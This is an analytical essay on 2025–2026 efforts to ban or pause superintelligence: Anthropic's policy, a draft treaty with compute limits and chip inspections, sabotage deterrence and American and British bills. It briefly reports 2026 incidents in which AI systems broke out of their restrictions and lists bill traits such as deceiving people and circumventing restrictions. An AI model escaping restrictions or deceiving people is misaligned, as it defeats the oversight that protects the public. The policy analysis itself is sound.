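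Other parts of Anthropic's policy became more demanding. The company now has to publish regular reports on its models' risks and, for the most capable models, let outside experts review them. It also publishes goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of these goals, building an automated way to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. This is progress, but the goals are not binding, and the company chooses ones it thinks it can reach.

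A revision in April 2026 added that Anthropic might pause even when neither condition applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September for slowing all frontier AI development, and in late November the company delayed its next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors at least did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training, which Anthropic promised in 2023.

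## 2025 to mid-2026: a draft treaty and how it would be checked

The pause letter of 2023 proposed no inspections or penalties. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence but again did not say how to enforce it. A month later a group of researchers published a draft treaty with numerical limits, inspections and penalties up to military force. They think it would work if governments adopted it soon, and they openly describe how it could fail.

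### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 1,000 signatures, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025). The first signers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The charge of Luddism hardly fits two of the first signers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made today's AI systems possible.

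Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The quotation comes from the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Russell's description leaves out the condition of public support. If scientists agreed that a design was safe but most voters still opposed it, the prohibition would continue. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or who would decide that one exists.

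The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. In it, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until scientists can show that it is safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides that figure into 30% who said never and 34% who would accept it once it was safe. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone without an opinion.

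In a poll of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated AI development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Yet most respondents expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, which suggests that many want a rule but doubt it would hold. The institute is a campaigning organisation, so its poll deserves some caution, but the margin in favour of regulation was large.

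A critic of the statement raised the same doubt in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, writing that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". The statement doesn't address this, because it doesn't mention enforcement.

### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do offer a reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would apply the rules from day to day.

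The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build such an AI. Inspectors would then only have to prove that the training took place. The American planners of 1946 had a similar idea for nuclear plants.

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
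|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running those models but could not change them much. Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for what a system can do, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

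To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site. Members would register all such clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their property, but some would have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

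Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which the ban begins. A small group could therefore reach the monitoring threshold, but would find it impractical to reach the ban threshold.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible while one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, though China is developing its own suppliers.

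Limits on chips would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling an inspector.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on decentralised training, which spreads one training run over many sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited kinds of research. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

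The loss of AI's benefits is a serious objection to this part of the plan, because the halt might last for decades. Under the earlier assumption that the benefits would be spread equally over a century, a 30-year halt would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 percentage points. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies their treaty, but under the same assumption that chance would justify a halt of at most ten years. Their case for a longer halt depends on also counting the other losses from extinction, beginning with the deaths of everyone alive. Most people would count those losses, and the public would also keep the AI it already has during the halt.

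### Penalties, outsiders and the veto

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next company might take a couple of years. The draft therefore puts pressure on states that refuse to join. Members could buy AI chips, but non-members generally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them.

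If an outsider or a member seemed to be working towards superintelligence, the coalition would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also allows stronger measures, called Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They require credible evidence, must be proportionate and must stop once the threat has gone. A state that takes them must explain its purpose publicly and may not annex territory. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules.

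A country that has not signed the treaty has made no such promise, so striking it carries the same risk of retaliation as Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, so in practice the requirement also depends on the threat of force.

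The draft's weakest provision is probably the veto. An accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Baruch opposed a veto for the same reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has no right to refuse an inspection.

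Two other provisions partly compensate. The United States and China would each gather their own intelligence, and any member could take a Protective Action without the council's prior approval. But a great power that blocked an inspection could still be attacked, and an attack needs good evidence more than any other step does.

### How the treaty would begin and end

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a hypothetical path in six stages. The United States and China would first share limited information about chips and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test inspections on each other, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The last two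 stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely, so the draft is a very long pause rather than a ban.

Once the treaty was in force, inspectors would start with the largest clusters. They would aim to monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a slow start gives a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

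They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Safety researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The list omits public support, one of the two conditions in the 2025 statement. The treaty text itself has no end date or conditions for ending, and either the United States or China could veto any relaxation.

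### Checking the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check each other's chips. The table combines its findings with the later estimates in the draft treaty.

| Method | What it detects | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Chips missing from declared sites | Ready now | Inspectors must know the site exists |
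| Satellite images and electricity data | Undeclared sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Ready now | Smaller sites don't stand out |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved | Rough versions in months, secure ones in two to five years | An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Power and network readings inside a data centre | Forbidden training | Needs research | A capable state may disguise the work |
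| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing, but they hinder large training runs | Nearly ready | New training methods may need less communication |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | False entries in the owner's records | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computer that repeats it |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Work that doesn't match the records | One version could be ready to fit in under two years | It must resist tampering by a state |
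| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Ready now | Someone has to take the risk of talking |

Servers in known places can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity.

Chips constantly exchange large updates while training a model, but a chip that is answering users sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another and give the group a slow link to everything outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a larger training run.

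A data centre could also account for how its chips were used, to show that too few hours are unexplained for a forbidden training run. A run of 10^24 operations would take a single H100 about 11,700 days. A centre with 100,000 H100s has nine million chip-days in each 90-day period, so the run would use only 0.13% of the total, and few accounts are precise enough to reveal that. A run of 10^26 operations would use 13%, which would be much harder to hide. Inspectors are therefore likely to catch a run far above the limit in a declared data centre, but could miss one just above it.

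When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of the technical methods were years from use. They stayed hopeful because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the technology. The difficulty then becomes political, because a government has to let foreigners into its data centres.

### Checking research

Research is harder to detect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check whether limits on research are being followed, but it does not decide which research to ban.

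Small experiments are the hardest to find. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", and the draft treaty would let anyone keep twice as many chips without monitoring. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so researchers who want to know which ideas matter need more chips, and that makes their work easier to notice.

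For known AI companies, Scher favours automatic review. To protect trade secrets, an AI system would read all the company's code and alert human inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure the system saw everything and nobody had tricked it. They could also work permanently inside the company, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

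The best ways to find secret projects are ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A ban would also deter people whom inspectors never reach. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed for training would take at least 40 years instead of about four. But progress is irregular, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step.

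Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips, and there will be few or no human experts who could be interviewed or become informers. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Some of the most reliable detection methods depend on people, which is a good reason to act early. However, inspectors could watch AI systems more closely than human researchers, with fewer objections about privacy.

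Scher acknowledges that a government could use the same tools to persecute its critics or suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because between one and ten people might control it. This reply works for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but not for someone who thinks it is far off and would be living under the surveillance in the meantime.

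### A secret project with 1,000 chips

Suppose a state signs the treaty, keeps 1,000 H100s off the register and puts 100 people to work on superintelligence at a hidden site. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates for foreign inspectors to show how the size of such a site affects the chance of finding it.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Satellite images | Electricity data |
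|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little use |
| 100 | 4 months | Little use | Little use |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use |

With 1,000 chips, the project would pass the treaty's limit in 12 days. But reaching 10^26 operations would take more than three years, unless its researchers found better methods. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, so inspectors might have years or only weeks to find the site.

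Sales records would be the best place to start. If the state bought the chips openly, the manufacturer's records would list 1,000 more than the register. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would supply 100 sites of this size. Their draft therefore includes surveillance of the black market, but that surveillance might not recover chips that disappeared before the treaty began.

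The limits on research would also help expose the project. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds are essential to the most advanced work. Inspectors who interviewed them and kept track of their jobs might notice if several disappeared into a government laboratory. If the project tried to use a declared data centre for extra computing power, a review of its training code could reveal unpublished methods.

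One of the 100 people might also talk. If each independently had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. The long secrecy of the much larger Soviet germ programme suggests that 1% is far too high for a state that screens and frightens its staff. The draft improves on the Biological Weapons Convention by offering informants and their families asylum, but they would still have to get out of the country.

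A private company would have little chance of evading all this, and a small state would probably fail too. The non-compliance objection is strongest for the United States and China, the two states the treaty needs most. They have the most chips and experts and could veto an inspection, so the treaty is weakest against them. Under the condition given earlier, only a high chance of detection would deter them if they think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance.

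Decentralised training is a further danger, because many modest sites could work together as one large one. The draft counts chips with fast connections as a single cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research that would make slow connections good enough for training. If such research succeeded anyway, inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites.

Scher and colleagues admit most of this. They say the treaty could fail because of states outside it or secret projects in member states, and that it is hard to predict how well the inspections would work. In setting their limits, they also assume that progress will keep requiring large amounts of computing. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, said its drafters were not policymakers or well versed in international law.

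The draft treaty deliberately compromises by letting chips continue to exist. A state that openly broke the treaty could move quickly with the chips it had, whereas rebuilding the chip industry after a worldwide shutdown might take a decade or more. The draft also acknowledges that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves. Inspectors would therefore need to reassure honest states as well as catch cheats.

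### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal relies on threats instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, then by bombing the data centres if necessary. States would know this and so would not try to build superintelligence.

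Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Root's model, discussed earlier, supports the prediction that rivals would resort to sabotage. The original proposal includes measures to keep the threats stable, such as telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

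MAIM requires no signature, so it could restrain a state that refused to join any agreement. But a state must detect a rival's project before it can threaten to attack it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detection is harder than the proposal assumes. Suppose, for example, that a rival makes a real attempt at superintelligence in one month out of fifty, and that a spy agency detects 90% of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other months. More than five in six of its alarms would then be false, and acting on a false alarm could start a war.

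*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* raises the related objection that MAIM has no stable equilibrium (a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone), so its uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

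The draft treaty shares some of these risks, since it also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Its advantage is that states could refer to inspections and a shared limit before they attacked, whereas under MAIM each would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far. The two proposals can also support each other, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors who can show that it isn't building a superintelligence.

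### Miotti's call for a treaty

In June 2026 the online magazine *Persuasion* published a shorter proposal by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Miotti had earlier proposed a treaty limiting training compute worldwide, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

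The argument in *Persuasion* rests on how few companies make advanced chips and how visible large data centres are. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images. Members would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti doesn't mention military strikes. This makes the plan easier to accept than the draft by Scher and colleagues, but less effective against a state that can withstand sanctions.

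As a recent example of state power over AI companies, Miotti also describes how the Trump administration barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. This supports the view that a government can quickly stop a company within its own territory, but it is much weaker evidence about what one government can do to another.

Miotti admits that Washington has little interest in international cooperation, but replies that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison confuses not using a weapon with not building one. A treaty against superintelligence would have to stop states from building it at all.

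The article warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so little computing power that nobody could monitor it. Scher and colleagues would try to delay that point by restricting research. Miotti's article proposes no such restrictions, so its inspections might not work for long even if governments adopted the plan quickly.

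## 2026: bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In June 2026 Andrea Miotti proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. Within three months, legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills that followed the same pattern. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that AI systems will escape human control. Neither bill is likely to become law soon, but both are detailed enough for critics to examine how they would apply to real AI systems.

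Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats.

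### What the American bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, one definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

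The bill would also forbid any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

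A separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a number that 10,000 H100 chips could perform in about 12 days. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president would therefore have a good deal of control over its length, and could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

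After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

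*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the bill's maximum prison term of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and says companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors say they are holding companies to their word, and quote earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. They complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic strengthened its filters against weapons requests to meet its own standard. But six months before the announcement, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which supports the sponsors' main point that a company can withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Casar told reporters that leaving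 companies to act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

### Would it ban today's AI?

The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the announcement did. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, whereas the bill requires that a system beat people at most tasks. A system that only matches people is usually called AGI, not superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day as the summary, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The summary's wording might have banned Astra permanently, but OpenAI could more easily argue that the bill does not cover it.

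The summary also gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity. That phrase is vague enough to cover a program that writes effective propaganda. The summary gave no compute threshold for the pause.

The bill's first definition still leaves unclear whom the system has to outperform. A court could reasonably find that a 2026 model outperforms an average person at most cognitive tasks, but it would be harder to find that the model outperforms specialists at most of their own work.

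The precursor traits extend the ban much further. In a press release for the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now.

This criticism is largely right. A model needs only one trait to be illegal, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. A company might argue that its models only help with research and don't automate it, and Epoch AI's finding that two models failed to invent a new training method would support that defence, but the models could still be illegal because of another trait. The word "possess" could also extend the offence to a university or hobbyist that had downloaded a capable model.

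The sponsors could reply that this is deliberate. Their announcement cites incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems broke out of their restrictions, so they think some existing systems are too dangerous. They also want the new department to "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that an owner could keep a system after making it safe. Some capabilities will be difficult to remove. Breaking into a computer takes much the same skill as finding and fixing its flaws, so a company may not be able to remove one ability without damaging the other.

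Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". The bill would allow medical systems only if they had none of the six traits. A program that reads X-rays would probably be allowed, but a general model that designs experiments might not be.

There is good reason to have a test besides compute, because on the trend described earlier, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years, well below the threshold for the pause. A rule about traits would still cover it. But the bill seems to treat a trait as either present or absent, when what matters is how well a system can hack or deceive. A rule that set a level for each trait, measured by a standard test, would exempt most of the harmless systems.

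Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness, a common standard in criminal law, normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Limiting the offence to intentional violations would excuse a company that saw clear signs of danger and carried on. But nobody can say with confidence which traits "could lead to" superintelligence, so an engineer would struggle to know which risks were criminal. The recklessness standard is defensible, but the offence needs a clearer definition.

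### The supporters and the Luddite label

Cappelletti quotes two of the AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", which is not the view of someone hostile to the technology. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. Scholz said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which supports a long pause but not necessarily a permanent ban.

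Prohibition in some form has even broader support. The signers of the 2025 statement ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, who disagrees with Sanders on most issues. The statement would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied, but the American bill has no such condition. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, slightly more Americans would accept superhuman AI once it was safe than would rule it out forever, so the bill's permanent prohibition matches the view of the smaller group.

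The charge that supporters are acting from self-interest is weak here, because no single self-interested motive explains a coalition of AI researchers, socialists and nationalists. The label "Luddite" fits Sanders best in its historical sense. The original Luddites objected more to the owners of machines than to the machines, and Sanders said that the future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". A critic who uses the word in this sense is describing Sanders's politics, and would still have to show that he is wrong about the danger.

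A bill can be bad even if a broad coalition supports it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, so he was not indifferent to the risk.

### Benefits, competition and the vote

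ITIF, the think tank behind the Luddite Award, responded on the day of the announcement. Its new president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). In the statement's headline, ITIF also said the bill would sacrifice American innovation and competitiveness.

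The argument about benefits is stronger against the pause and the precursor rules than against the ban on superintelligence. Castro and Casar both hope for medical breakthroughs but disagree about which systems are needed to produce them. A ban on superintelligence would forfeit little if narrower systems can deliver most of the cures, but the loss would be large and permanent if they can't. Nobody knows yet whether they can, which is a reason to prefer a rule that legislators must review after a fixed time.

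In the week of the bill's introduction, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Republicans controlled Congress in September, and Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass. But the bill was also meant to influence the midterm elections, which were six weeks away. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". According to Common Dreams, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder bill on 3 September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency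 publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely. The standards would cost companies very little and would not stop any of them from building a superintelligence.

### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new bill. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter of support. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, wrote the bill.

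An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare machines with people, so a machine that was brilliant at chemistry would be legal if the state could still control it.

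| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats people at most cognitive tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could defeat or evade the state's own forces |
| Warning signs | Six traits, including hacking and deceiving people | Four skills: hacking, manipulating people, raising money and developing dangerous technology |
| AI that does AI research | A forbidden ability | A forbidden activity |
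| Compute | Pause at 10^25 operations | No fixed limit, but major suppliers report who uses it |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |

The draft's offences are broader than its definition of superintelligence. Work designed to make an AI materially better at any of the four skills counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, an offence punishable by up to life in prison. It is no defence that the work was meant to do good or was part of research for another purpose. A security company that trained an AI to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, with their permission, might commit the offence, because the same skill would let the AI break in without permission.

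For companies, the maximum fine would be £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion could pay £3.65 billion, plus up to £5 million for each day the offence continued. Courts would normally have to order the forbidden model and every copy destroyed. The prohibitions would also apply to the government's own projects, which matters because critics of a ban worry most about states that would not comply.

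Ministers would write rules on how developers must avoid improving the four skills, for example by filtering training data. Before making the rules, they would have to tell Parliament which danger each precaution addresses, why they expect it to work, and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. They would review this explanation at least every six months. This would help keep the rules from spreading to harmless work.

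Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much each one used and, where known, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report suspected offences. Banks have similar duties to watch for money laundering. The records would make a domestic ban easier to enforce, and Britain could later offer them to foreign inspectors in return for records from their countries.

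Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In a July debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister had described AI policy mainly in terms of growth, along with the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies what models can do.

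The Commons set the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule have low priority on such days, and a single MP's objection can block one that the House has not had time to debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel's more modest aim is to make the government confront the danger and treat it as a national security priority.

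### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

S. 5493 will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably need a new bill. In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" to stop such self-improvement from going ahead unchecked until people had better control. He thought some Republicans might vote for it.

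The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, shares the concern. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats automated AI research as a threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act, and proposes starting with a special committee of both houses.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would address Good's worry that machines might improve themselves too fast for anyone to respond. Because it would let the public keep the AI products it already has, it is easier to defend than S. 5493 against the objection about lost benefits. But Casar would have to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the term appears only once in S. 5493, without a definition.

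The British draft is a better model than S. 5493 for restricting automated AI research. S. 5493 forbids any system that is *able* to automate AI research, whatever its owner uses it for. The British draft forbids the research itself, and only when an AI shapes the aims or methods without a person approving them before each important stage, so researchers could still use AI as an assistant.

The British draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it tests for dangerous skills, but not in its passage on AI research, so a company might comply by paying someone to approve every stage without reading it. Legislators could easily fix the wording, but it would be much harder to check whether an approval was genuine. Inspectors can count chips, but here they would have to judge whether a person understood a decision. Kurzweil's narrow rule about replicators had the same weakness.

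A narrow ban would also slow American companies less than a pause would. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's use in research accounted for most of the acceleration. If a ban removed only that effect, progress would fall to between a half and three-quarters of its current speed. A rival six months behind that kept going at today's speed would then catch up in 12 to 24 months, compared with six if the Americans stopped completely. These figures rest on the assumptions that the rest of AI progress follows the same pattern as well-specified tasks, and that the rival doesn't slow down as it runs out of American discoveries to copy. They suggest that Casar's narrower bill would be a form of pacing, and that a country could probably try it alone for a year without losing its lead.

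### Britain's plan for the G20

Sobel wants Britain to start international talks in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The draft bill also lists progress towards an international agreement as one of its official purposes. Sobel says that more than 125 parliamentarians have joined a coalition in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

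The G20 is an unpromising place to begin. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles on 1 and 2 September, a week before Sobel introduced his bill. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules to AI rather than create new regulators specifically for it. Britain would have to persuade the group to reverse a position Britain had just accepted. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any statement.

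This is a good reason for the campaigners' other idea, a "coalition of the willing" that would not wait for every state to agree. Its influence would depend on who joined. Britain makes none of the most advanced AI chips, but a coalition that included the Netherlands could restrict sales of ASML's chipmaking machines, which both superpowers want. The Dutch would have to give up a great deal of business, though, probably against American wishes.

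### What a ban in one country can do

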